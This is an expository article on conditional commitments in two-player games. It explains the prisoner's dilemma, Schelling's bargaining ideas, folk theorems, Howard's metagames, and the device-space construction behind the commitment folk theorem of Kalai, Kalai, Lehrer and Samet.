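# Conditional commitments in games and the commitment folk theorem of Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet

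## Games, commitments and the prisoner's dilemma

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes one agent's action depend on what other agents have committed to. For example, a country might bind itself to cut a tariff if its neighbour is also bound to cut one. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. It matters most when each party chooses sensibly, yet all end up worse off than they had to be. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that in any two-player game with finitely many options, conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

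### One game and its vocabulary

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player's payoff measures how much that player wants the outcome, whether for selfish reasons or not.

Suppose two people, Bill and Rose, own one cap each, his blue and hers red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep the cap or give it away. If both give, each ends up with a cap worth 2. If both keep, each has a cap worth 1. If only one gives, the keeper has two caps, worth 3 together, and the giver has nothing. Call giving "cooperate" and keeping "defect", and this is the prisoner's dilemma (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

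| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The caps come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), which also traces the game's history. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with a game of this structure in early 1950. Albert Tucker then added the story of two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

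A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "defect". A mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If Row tosses a fair coin to decide and Column cooperates, Row's expected payoff is half of 2 plus half of 3, or 2.5.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the opponent does. Against a cooperator, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; against a defector, 1 and 0. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, so Row need not guess what Column will do, and Column is in the same position. (A strategy weakly dominates another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more.)

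A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation gives both players 2 instead of 1. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the two with unequal payoffs, where only one player defects, so an efficient outcome can still be unfair.

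A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' actions. Players who randomize separately cannot produce all of these distributions. For example, a traffic light gives one road green exactly when the other has red, whereas drivers who tossed private coins would sometimes both go. In the cap game, a single public coin toss could decide which player gives up a cap and which ends up with both, for an expected payoff of 1.5 each.

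The feasible payoffs are the pairs of expected payoffs that correlated strategies can yield. On a graph, they fill the four-sided figure whose corners are the payoff pairs in the table's four cells. The pair (2.5, 1) is feasible because an even lottery between (2, 2) and (3, 0) produces it, but (3, 3) lies outside the figure and is not feasible.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. For player *i* in a two-player game it is

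min over σ₋ᵢ of [ max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the player's own mixed strategy, σ₋ᵢ the opponent's, and uᵢ the expected payoff. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row's best response is to defect, which yields 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Column makes this as small as possible by setting *q* to zero, so Row's minmax payoff is 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least the minmax payoff. In the cap game the payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational fill a smaller figure with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). Nothing outside it could be an equilibrium, with or without commitments that leave players free to decline them, because a player who expected less than 1 could simply defect.

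### Why giving up freedom can pay

In a game, having an extra option can hurt a player, because the other players react to the options that player has. Someone deciding alone can always ignore an extra option, so it does no harm. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this observation, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

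Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows this valuation won't believe the buyer's refusal to pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer would therefore refuse to pay more than $16,000, and the seller can accept that price or lose the sale.

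The bet works only if the seller sees it and the buyer cannot undo it. Schelling noted that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which would put the bargaining back where it began. If the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet on $19,000, there is no sale.

The house-buyer binds himself to extract a concession, but a commitment can also make others willing to deal with the person who makes it. Schelling observed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. A promise that the other party can enforce is necessary whenever an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat, as it does for both players in the prisoner's dilemma.

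Better communication does not remove the incentive to defect. Both players already know everything about the game, and each gains by defecting whatever the other says or intends. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues make this point in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of how research on artificial intelligence might help people and machines cooperate. They distinguish such commitment problems, where agents cannot make credible promises or threats, from failures caused by missing information.

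### An unconditional promise and a conditional one

A binding promise by one player to cooperate doesn't solve the dilemma, because it doesn't change the other player's incentive to defect. Suppose Row makes such a promise and Column knows it. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so Column defects. Row gets 0, instead of the 1 Row would have had without the promise.

David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn ripens later would gain by helping today if he could rely on the other to help him tomorrow. But by tomorrow the other will already have had his help and will have no reason to return it. Neither helps, and both lose their harvests.

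If both players promised unconditionally to cooperate, they would get (2, 2). But Row does better by not promising, whether or not Column is bound to cooperate, and gets 3 if Column is bound and 1 if not. The same is true for Column, so the choice of whether to promise is another prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs.

Schelling analyzed this game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with every payoff lower by one, and compared it with a game in which a single unconditional promise is enough to secure cooperation. In the payoffs used here, the second game differs only in that Column gets 1 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Column then prefers to cooperate if Row does, and would defect only for fear that Row will defect. Row's promise to cooperate removes that fear. An unconditional promise can therefore secure cooperation when the other player would defect only out of distrust,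 but not when that player would gain by defecting against a cooperator.

A conditional promise to cooperate can remove the other player's temptation to defect. Suppose Row is bound by the rule "I cooperate if you are bound to cooperate too; otherwise I defect." Column can no longer get 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and instead gets 2 by accepting a matching commitment, 1 by defecting, or 0 by cooperating without being bound, because Row's rule then prescribes defection. Column therefore loses 1 by defecting instead of committing, whereas defecting against an unconditional cooperator would gain 1.

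If both players may adopt this rule, or may stay free and simply cooperate or defect, the game becomes:

| | Conditional commitment | Free, cooperates | Free, defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional commitment** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Free, cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Free, defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kalai and colleagues present essentially this table as a divorce settlement, in which each spouse may hire a "flexible" lawyer who is cooperative towards another flexible lawyer and aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring one is weakly dominant, because the conditional commitment does as well as uncommitted defection against an uncommitted opponent, and better against an opponent who has made the same commitment. Both players committing is an equilibrium, and neither has to trust the other to reach it.

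The table shows two qualifications. It is still an equilibrium for both players to stay uncommitted and defect, because Row gains nothing by committing if Column will defect regardless. The rule also depends on what the other player *is bound to do*, so someone or something must be able to tell a bound player from a free one who merely promises to cooperate.

### Kinds of commitment

Schelling distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. "I will pay no more than $16,000" is an ordinary commitment, and "if you strike, I will strike back" is a threat. A conditional commitment often contains both a promise and a threat. In the 1956 essay, Schelling gave a game in which one player must commit both to forgo an advantage if the other complies and to harm them both if the other does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast,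 only the promise to cooperate goes against Row's interest at the moment of acting, because the threat is to defect against a defector, which Row would do anyway.

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if a single agent can put it into effect, and multilateral if it needs the consent of several. It is unconditional if it fixes an action, and conditional if the action depends on what others do or on events.

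Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because any step that is hard to reverse will serve. A large shop makes one when it signs on early as the "anchor tenant" of a new development, as does a big firm that adopts a technical standard and expects others to follow. Unilateral conditional commitments can achieve more, but Dafoe and colleagues consider them much harder to make, probably because an agent has to tie itself to a whole set of responses instead of a single action. Legal contracts are the standard multilateral case, since they take effect only when all the parties have signed. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral.

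The two lines are less independent than they look. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state unilaterally commits to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states make the same commitment. Once enough have joined, the result is the same as if they had all agreed to an unconditional rule together. The pair of matching commitments in the cap game likewise amounts to a contract, although the players never negotiated one.

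Commitments also differ in how they are enforced. A "hard" device removes options, as when an invading army burns its boats, while a "soft" device keeps every option open but penalizes some, like the house-buyer's $5,000. Schelling showed with numerical examples that a soft device works only if the penalty is large enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the fine for breaking a promise to cooperate has to exceed 1, the gain from defecting.

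### Cooperation through repetition

Long before anyone had a general theory of conditional commitments, game theorists knew that repeating the prisoner's dilemma can also lead players to cooperate. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player who defects against it gains once but does worse afterwards, because tit-for-tat defects in return.

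How much later payoffs matter depends on the player's patience. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for ever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Defecting for ever brings 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating for ever is at least as good as defecting for ever when δ is ½ or more. The threshold is the same when the alternative is to switch between defection and cooperation every round.

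The folk theorem generalizes this from one strategy in one game to all of them. It got its name because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin state a version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs, provided the players discount the future sufficiently little. In the proof, the players follow a pattern of actions that yields those averages. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff from then on, and for a patient player that loss outweighs any momentary gain.

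The result has well-known weaknesses. It requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they do know, they will defect in that round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The punishments may also be ones that nobody would want to carry out, although Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, for two players, a scheme with punishments of limited length avoids this problem. Finally, the theorem allows far too many outcomes to serve as a prediction. For patient players, permanent cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are permanent defection and many outcomes in between.

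The 2010 theorem has that last weakness too, because its equilibria yield the same set of payoffs as those of the repeated game, as Kalai and colleagues point out. But it does not require the game to be repeated. In a repeated game, the other player retaliates against a defector in the next round, whereas a player who declines the matching commitment in the table above faces retaliation in the same play.

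## Conditioning on actions and conditioning on commitments

The rule that secures cooperation in the cap game is "I cooperate if you are bound to cooperate too; otherwise I defect." This rule depends on the other player's commitment. Most people would simplify it to "I'll do what you do," which depends on the other player's action instead. When both players adopt rules of that kind, the rules may not determine what either player does.

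### Rules that leave the outcome open

Kalai and colleagues give two examples from the prisoner's dilemma. If both players commit to matching each other, they can keep their commitments by both cooperating or by both defecting, and the commitments don't determine which. If Row commits to matching Column and Column commits to doing the opposite of Row, they cannot both keep their commitments, because whenever Row matches Column, Column has failed to do the opposite.

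Against an opponent with two actions there are four possible rules: cooperate regardless, defect regardless, match, and do the opposite. The table lists the pairs of actions that are consistent with each pair of rules (C for cooperate, D for defect, Row's action first):

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect | Column: match | Column: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
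| **Row: defect** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| **Row: match** | C, C | D, D | C, C or D, D | none |
| **Row: opposite** | D, C | C, D | none | C, D or D, C |

Twelve of the sixteen cells contain exactly one outcome, because in each of them at least one player's action does not depend on the other's. In the four cells at the bottom right, each player's action depends on the other's, and none of these cells contains exactly one outcome.

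Prices can fail in the same way. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. The first shop's price must then be p₁ = p₂ − 50 and the second's p₂ = p₁ − 50. Together these give p₁ = p₁ − 100, which no price satisfies. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, the 2007 version of their paper, add that if the shops kept adjusting their prices to honour the advertisements, they would never finish. (Computer programs that try to work out each other's output can also run for ever.)

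Having the players move in turn, so that the second can match the first player's action, does not prevent defection. Hume's farmers act in turn and still lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy models this version as a game in which Row picks an action and Column picks one of the four rules for responding to it, without either knowing the other's choice. In the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, Row defects and Column's rule is to defect whatever Row does.

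The result changes if Column can announce a binding rule before Row moves. In *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019) study a leader who promises to defect if the follower defects and to cooperate with probability *p* if the follower cooperates. With the cap game's payoffs, the follower gets 2*p* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the follower cooperates if *p* is more than ½. The leader then gets 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*. By setting *p* just above ½, the leader can get almost 2.5, while the follower gets barely more than 1. No circularity arises, because only the leader conditions on the other's action. But the leader's advantage gives each player a reason to want that role, and the circularity returns if both take it.

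### Howard's hierarchy of reaction rules

Nigel Howard, who made the first systematic study of such rules, avoided the circularity by arranging them in levels. In his 1971 book on "metagames", he started from the base game and built a series of new games. In each new game, one player's strategies are functions that assign an action to each strategy the other player had in the previous game. A rule can therefore refer only to rules from a lower level, so following the references down always ends in a pair of actions.

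In the prisoner's dilemma, the first step can give Column the four rules in the table above. This produces the same game as moving in turn, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. The next step lets Row choose a response to each of Column's four rules, which gives Row 2⁴ = 16 strategies. One is to cooperate if Column's rule is to match and defect otherwise. If Row adopts this strategy and Column adopts the matching rule, Row cooperates, Column matches, and both get 2.

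Neither player can gain by switching. If Column switches to defecting regardless, Row defects too and Column gets 1. If Column switches to cooperating regardless, or to doing the opposite of Row, Row defects while Column cooperates, and Column gets 0. Since Column matches Row's action, Row can reach only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and Row prefers mutual cooperation. Howard found that cooperation is also an equilibrium in every game higher in the hierarchy.

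It is doubtful how much guidance this gives the players. Howard, in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), called the solution "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it identifies cooperation as an equilibrium but is not advice to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises three difficulties: how the players decide which level to play at, how they decide who matches and who responds to the matching, and why either should carry out an announced intention when that player would do better by ignoring it. In the example, Column would get 3 by defecting once Row had cooperated. Babajanyan and colleagues likewise observe that Howard's construction simply assumes that a player's last move agrees with the reaction that player announced.

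The last of these difficulties is not specific to Howard, since any theory of commitment has to assume that commitments bind. The other two are more damaging because they come from the hierarchy itself. The cooperative equilibrium gives the players different roles although the game is symmetric. The LessWrong post *confusions re higher level game theory* builds a similar hierarchy and runs into the same obstacle. Two strategies determine a pair of actions if one is a level above the other, but not if they are on the same level. One could give each player a strategy on each of two neighbouring levels, but then there are two ways to compute the actions, and they may give different results. If each player instead tries to find out the other's level and play one level above it, two identical players get stuck in a loop.

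The hierarchy also grows quickly. A third step in the prisoner's dilemma would give Column 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strategies, one for each way of responding to Row's sixteen strategies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such complexity is why Howard's model found few applications.

### Fixed points and a penalty for disagreement

Another approach keeps the simple rules and adds a convention for the cases in which they fail. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let each player submit a rule that assigns one of the player's own actions to every combination of actions by the others. In symbols, player *i*'s rule is a function

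ρᵢ : S₋ᵢ → Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the set of player *i*'s actions and S₋ᵢ the set of combinations of everyone else's. One can imagine the players sending their rules to a computer or to a third party they trust.

A combination of actions *s* is a fixed point of the rules if ρᵢ(s₋ᵢ) = sᵢ for every player, meaning that each player takes the action their rule prescribes given the others' actions. The rules form an agreement if they have a fixed point that every player likes at least as well as any other fixed point. The players then receive the payoffs from that fixed point. Otherwise there is a disagreement, and every player receives the worst payoff in the game, which Bastianello and Ismail set at zero.

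This settles both examples from the prisoner's dilemma. Two matchers have two fixed points, but both players prefer mutual cooperation, so they agree on it and get 2 each. A matcher and a player who does the opposite have no fixed point and get 0 each. Two matchers are also in equilibrium, because against a matcher a player gets 2 by matching or by cooperating regardless, 1 by defecting regardless, and 0 by doing the opposite.

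For two players, Bastianello and Ismail prove that an outcome can arise in equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least

max over sᵢ of [ min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ],

which is the most the player can guarantee with a definite action, whatever the other does. To support such an outcome, let each player's rule be "if you do your part, I do mine; if you do anything else, I take the action that is worst for you given what you did". A player who departs from this either causes a disagreement, and gets the worst payoff, or brings about a new fixed point in which the other player's rule inflicts the punishment. In the second case the player gets no more than the guaranteed amount, and so gains nothing. Conversely, if an outcome gave a player less than that amount, the player could adopt the guaranteeing action as an unconditional rule and do better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the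 worst response to a defector is to defect, so the rule that supports mutual cooperation is the matching rule itself.

Much here depends on the penalty, which is an odd thing to add to a game. In the cap game, no combination of actions, and no lottery over combinations, gives both players 0. So if a matcher meets a player who does the opposite, someone outside the game would have to impose the penalty by taking both caps away.

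With four or more players, the penalty is strong enough that any combination of actions can arise in equilibrium, however bad it is. Bastianello and Ismail choose rules such that no single player can create a new fixed point by changing their own rule. For four players, one such set of rules divides them into two pairs. Each player's assigned action is their part in whichever combination is to be the equilibrium outcome. Players 1 and 2 take their assigned actions if players 3 and 4 both take theirs. Otherwise, player 1 takes their assigned action exactly when player 2 does, while player 2 takes theirs exactly when player 1 does not. Players 3 and 4 have the same rules with the pairs exchanged.

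All four rules are consistent with the assigned actions. Suppose player 1 switches to another rule. If player 1 or player 2 then deviates from the assigned action, the rules of players 3 and 4 contradict each other, so there is no fixed point. If players 1 and 2 both take their assigned actions, so do players 3 and 4, and the outcome is unchanged. Player 1 can therefore only reproduce the old outcome or trigger the penalty. The same holds for the other three players, even if the assigned outcome gives some of them less than they could guarantee themselves in the base game.

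This cannot happen with two players, because if one acts unconditionally, only the other's rule has to be satisfied, and a single rule can always be satisfied. For larger groups, Bastianello and Ismail respond to the problem by looking for equilibria that also withstand joint changes of rule by several players.

Bastianello and Ismail also try a milder convention, under which a disagreement gives each player the average of the payoffs that the rules point to. If a matcher meets a player who does the opposite, their rules point to all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so each player gets (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5. That is still less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so two matchers remain in equilibrium. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 6 instead of 3, the average would be 2.25, and a player facing a matcher would gain by deliberately causing a disagreement.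 They prove that every two-player game still has an equilibrium under this convention, but whether cooperation is among the equilibria can depend on the convention chosen for incompatible rules.

### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues remove the circularity by making each commitment depend on the opponent's commitment rather than the opponent's action. Each player picks a commitment device, such as a lawyer, an advertisement or a contract, which selects the player's action based on the device the opponent picked. The two devices therefore determine both actions directly, and nobody has to solve for two actions that depend on each other.

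Each shop's advertisement must therefore yield a definite price for every possible advertisement by the competitor. The newspaper could require each advertisement to consist of a posted price pᵢ and a rule hᵢ for responding to the competitor's posted price. The selling prices are then h₁(p₂) and h₂(p₁). If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. These prices are well defined, though a customer might feel cheated because neither shop has undercut the price the other actually charges. Price-matching guarantees fit the same format.

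In the formal model, the base game G has two players. Each player i has a finite set of actions Sᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ, and S = S₁ × S₂.

- **Devices.** Each player *i* has a non-empty set Dᵢ of devices.
- **Response function.** Rᵢ(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) is the action that device dᵢ selects for player *i* when the opponent has device d₋ᵢ. The two functions together form the joint response function R : D₁ × D₂ → S, which gives the pair of actions for every pair of devices.
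- **Device space.** This consists of both sets of devices together with R, and is written 𝒟 = (D₁ × D₂, R).
- **Commitment game.** In the game G^𝒟, the players simultaneously choose devices d₁ and d₂, and player *i* receives uᵢ(R(d₁, d₂)).

Any function R from pairs of devices to pairs of actions is allowed, so there is no further consistency condition to check. Every outcome of the commitment game is also an outcome of the base game, and no outside penalty is needed. An equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices, in which neither player could do better by switching to another device, given how the opponent's device would respond to the switch.

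The 2007 version compares this step to one that John Harsanyi took in 1967 for games with private information. Players in such games have beliefs about each other's beliefs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this hierarchy with a single "type" for each player. A device similarly replaces Howard's hierarchy of reactions to reactions.

The devices have to be given in advance, however. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on artificial agents that negotiate, describes each commitment in the model as a function from the other players' commitments to an action, but no device space can contain every such function. If each player has two actions and Column has four devices, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions for Row. Giving Row all 16 would create 2¹⁶ possible functions for Column, and so on. Even infinite sets do not help, because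 each player's set would have to be larger than the other's. Somebody must therefore decide which devices are admissible, as the newspaper does in the example. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside authority should do this or whether players could develop a shared language of commitments on their own.

### What makes a device space voluntary

A device space could easily force cooperation, for instance by containing only devices that cooperate. To exclude such cases, Kalai and colleagues concentrate on device spaces that are voluntary, which means that each player may still play the base game without making a commitment. Formally, for every action sᵢ the set Dᵢ must contain a "neutral" device n(sᵢ) with two properties:

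1. **Unconditioned play:** Rᵢ(n(sᵢ), d₋ᵢ) = sᵢ for every device d₋ᵢ of the opponent. The neutral device for an action selects that action against everything.
2. **Private play:** R₋ᵢ(d₋ᵢ, n(sᵢ)) = R₋ᵢ(d₋ᵢ, n(s′ᵢ)) for every device d₋ᵢ of the opponent and all actions sᵢ and s′ᵢ. The opponent's device responds in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices.

An opponent's device may depend on whether a player has made a commitment, but not on which action an uncommitted player has chosen. The base game is a trivial example in which actions are the only devices.

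Without private play, the freedom to decline a commitment may be worth little. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row gets 1 and Column gets 0 if the coins match, and the payoffs are reversed if they differ. In the base game, Column can secure an expected payoff of ½ by choosing at random. But if Row had a device that always showed the same side as an uncommitted Column, Column would get 0 every time, even when choosing at random.

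Bastianello and Ismail's rules have this effect because they depend on the action itself. In their game, Column can submit an unconditional rule, but Row's rule can still depend on the action that Column's rule prescribes. Their theorem therefore uses the amount a player can guarantee with a definite action, which is 0 in matching pennies. It allows an equilibrium in which both players show heads and Column gets nothing.

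In a voluntary device space, every equilibrium gives each player at least the minmax payoff. If a player stays uncommitted, the opponent's choice of device determines the probabilities of the opponent's actions, regardless of which action the player takes. The player can therefore choose a best response to those probabilities, which by definition yields at least the minmax payoff.

### The flexible and the tough lawyer

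The divorce settlement fits this model. Besides acting alone or hiring a flexible lawyer, who is cooperative only towards another flexible lawyer, each spouse may now hire a tough one, who is aggressive towards everyone (that is, always defects). Lawyers know each other's type. Each player thus has four devices, two of them neutral. With the payoffs of the cap game, the commitment game is:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Alone, cooperative | Alone, aggressive |
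|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alone, cooperative** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alone, aggressive** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The device space is voluntary. It allows unconditioned play because an unrepresented player takes the chosen action whatever the opponent does. It allows private play because each of the opponent's devices leads to the same action whether an unrepresented player means to cooperate or to be aggressive. This is why a flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards an unrepresented spouse who means to cooperate. A lawyer who cooperated with that spouse would also have to cooperate with an unrepresented spouse who meant to be aggressive.

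The flexible lawyer remains weakly dominant when the tough one is available. It gives Row payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 1 against Column's four devices in order, while the tough lawyer gives 1, 1, 3 and 1, the same as being aggressive alone.

Flexible against flexible is therefore still an equilibrium. Both players use the same device, so there is no need to settle who matches and who responds to the matching, as there was in Howard's solution. The response function specifies what two flexible lawyers do when they meet, so "cooperative towards its own kind" is not ambiguous in the way that two players matching each other would be.

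It is also an equilibrium for both players to hire the tough lawyer, who is aggressive towards everyone. If Column does so, Row gets 1 from hiring either lawyer or from being aggressive without one, and 0 from being cooperative without one. Row therefore has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither does Column. The same holds if either or both players are aggressive without a lawyer. There are therefore four equilibria with payoffs of (1, 1) and one with (2, 2).

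The bad equilibria are fragile, though. If Row thinks there is a probability *q* that Column will hire a flexible lawyer, hiring one too is worth exactly *q* more to Row than being aggressive, so it is the better choice whenever *q* is above zero. This depends on the commitment being free, and the 2007 version assumes that lawyers' fees are negligible. With a fee of *k*, a flexible lawyer is worth hiring only if *q* is greater than *k*. Two flexible lawyers are still an equilibrium as long as the fee is below 1, but so is mutual aggression without lawyers, and a player who alone hires a flexible lawyer now loses the fee.

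## The commitment folk theorem and its proof

Flexible lawyers support mutual cooperation in one game. The commitment folk theorem generalizes this result to every feasible, individually rational outcome of every finite two-player game.

Kalai and colleagues call a device space complete for a base game if, for every individually rational correlated strategy, some Nash equilibrium of the commitment game yields the same payoffs. The equilibrium may be mixed, with the players choosing their devices at random. The theorem is that every finite two-player game has a complete, voluntary device space.

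A single device space has to work for all the outcomes. If each outcome needed its own space, whoever built the space would in effect choose the outcome, whereas a complete space leaves that choice to the players.

### Two obstacles

In the prisoner's dilemma, both the good outcome and the punishment are single cells of the table. Kalai and colleagues use two other games to show why a general proof is harder. In *fight-or-relinquish*, each player can fight for a prize or give it up:

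| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting strictly dominates relinquishing, since it yields 2 instead of 0 if the opponent fights and 10 instead of 0 if the opponent relinquishes. Each player's minmax payoff is 2. The feasible and individually rational payoff pairs form a triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2).

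An obvious compromise is (5, 5), which is efficient and treats the players equally. But no cell gives both players more than 2, so they can reach (5, 5) only through an even lottery between the two cells in which one fights and the other relinquishes. If the players randomize separately, they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish. When each fights with probability *p*, each expects 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3⅛ (at *p* = ⅝). Program equilibrium in its original form does no better than this. The players could take turns relinquishing in a repeated game, but not in a game played once.

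The *game with fighting options* adds a second obstacle by splitting fighting into two styles. The "trend setter" wants the styles to differ, and the "copier" wants them to match:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

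If the copier always punishes with style A, the trend setter can respond with style B and get 3. If the copier instead picks a style by tossing a fair coin, the trend setter expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from either style. The trend setter's minmax payoff is therefore 2, and by the same reasoning so is the copier's. The triangle of feasible, individually rational payoffs is the same as before, but now no cell of the table lies in it, and an effective punishment has to be random.

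Devices in this model cannot toss coins, because the response function assigns a definite action to each pair of devices. But a player can toss a coin beforehand to choose between a device that punishes with style A and one that punishes with style B. The opponent's device responds to the chosen device, so it may respond to the result of the toss. Suppose the trend setter had a device that used style B against devices that punish with style A, and style A against devices that punish with style B. The trend setter would then get 3 whichever way the coin landed. That punishment would still be enough to deter a deviation from (5, 5), but not from (2, 8), because the trend setter would prefer 3 to 2.

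### The universal device space

Kalai and colleagues overcome both obstacles with a space in which devices respond to some features of the opponent's device but not to others. Each device consists of three parts:

- **A target *x*.** This is a correlated strategy, meaning a probability for each cell of the base game's table. A player who doesn't want to commit enters the symbol ⊥ instead.
- **A number *r*** between 0 and 1.
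- **A fall-back action *s***, which is one of the player's own actions.

If both players name the same target, their two numbers together select a cell of the table, and each device plays its part in that cell. If the targets differ, or if either player enters ⊥, both devices play their fall-back actions. In symbols, R((x₁, r₁, s₁), (x₂, r₂, s₂)) equals

- f(x₁, r) if x₁ = x₂ ≠ ⊥, where r is the fractional part of r₁ + r₂;
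- (s₁, s₂) otherwise.

The fractional part is what remains after dropping the whole number in front of the decimal point.

The function f maps a target x and a number r to a cell. One way to define it is to list the M cells in a fixed order, write p₁, …, p_M for their probabilities under x, and let f(x, r) be the first cell *j* for which p₁ + … + pⱼ exceeds r. The cells then occupy consecutive stretches of the line from 0 to 1, each as long as its cell's probability, and f picks the cell whose stretch contains r. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, each cell comes up with the probability that x gives it.

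The flexible lawyer is the special case for the prisoner's dilemma in which the target is mutual cooperation with certainty and the fall-back is to defect. It cooperates with any device that has the same target and defects against every other device.

The space is voluntary because (⊥, 0, s) is a neutral device for the action s. It satisfies unconditioned play because it selects s against every device. It satisfies private play because the opponent's device selects its own fall-back action against it, and that action doesn't depend on s.

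Building this space requires knowing the players' actions but not their payoffs, as Kalai and colleagues note in the 2007 version, so an outsider could do it. The prisoner's dilemma and fight-or-relinquish can share one space, since each player has two actions in both games. Only the players need to know the payoffs, to choose their targets and fall-back actions.

### The equilibrium for (5, 5)

In fight-or-relinquish, the target that supports (5, 5) is x = (0, ½, ½, 0), with the cells ordered (fight, fight), (fight, relinquish), (relinquish, fight), (relinquish, relinquish) and Row's action given first. Numbers below 0.5 select the cell in which Row fights and Column relinquishes, and numbers from 0.5 upwards select the reverse. Both players name this target, choose fighting as their fall-back, and pick their numbers at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

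Suppose Row picks 0.7 and Column picks 0.6. The sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so Row fights and Column relinquishes, for payoffs of 10 and 0. If Column had picked 0.9, the sum would have been 1.6 and Column would have won the prize. Column could not have known this, because the players choose their devices simultaneously.

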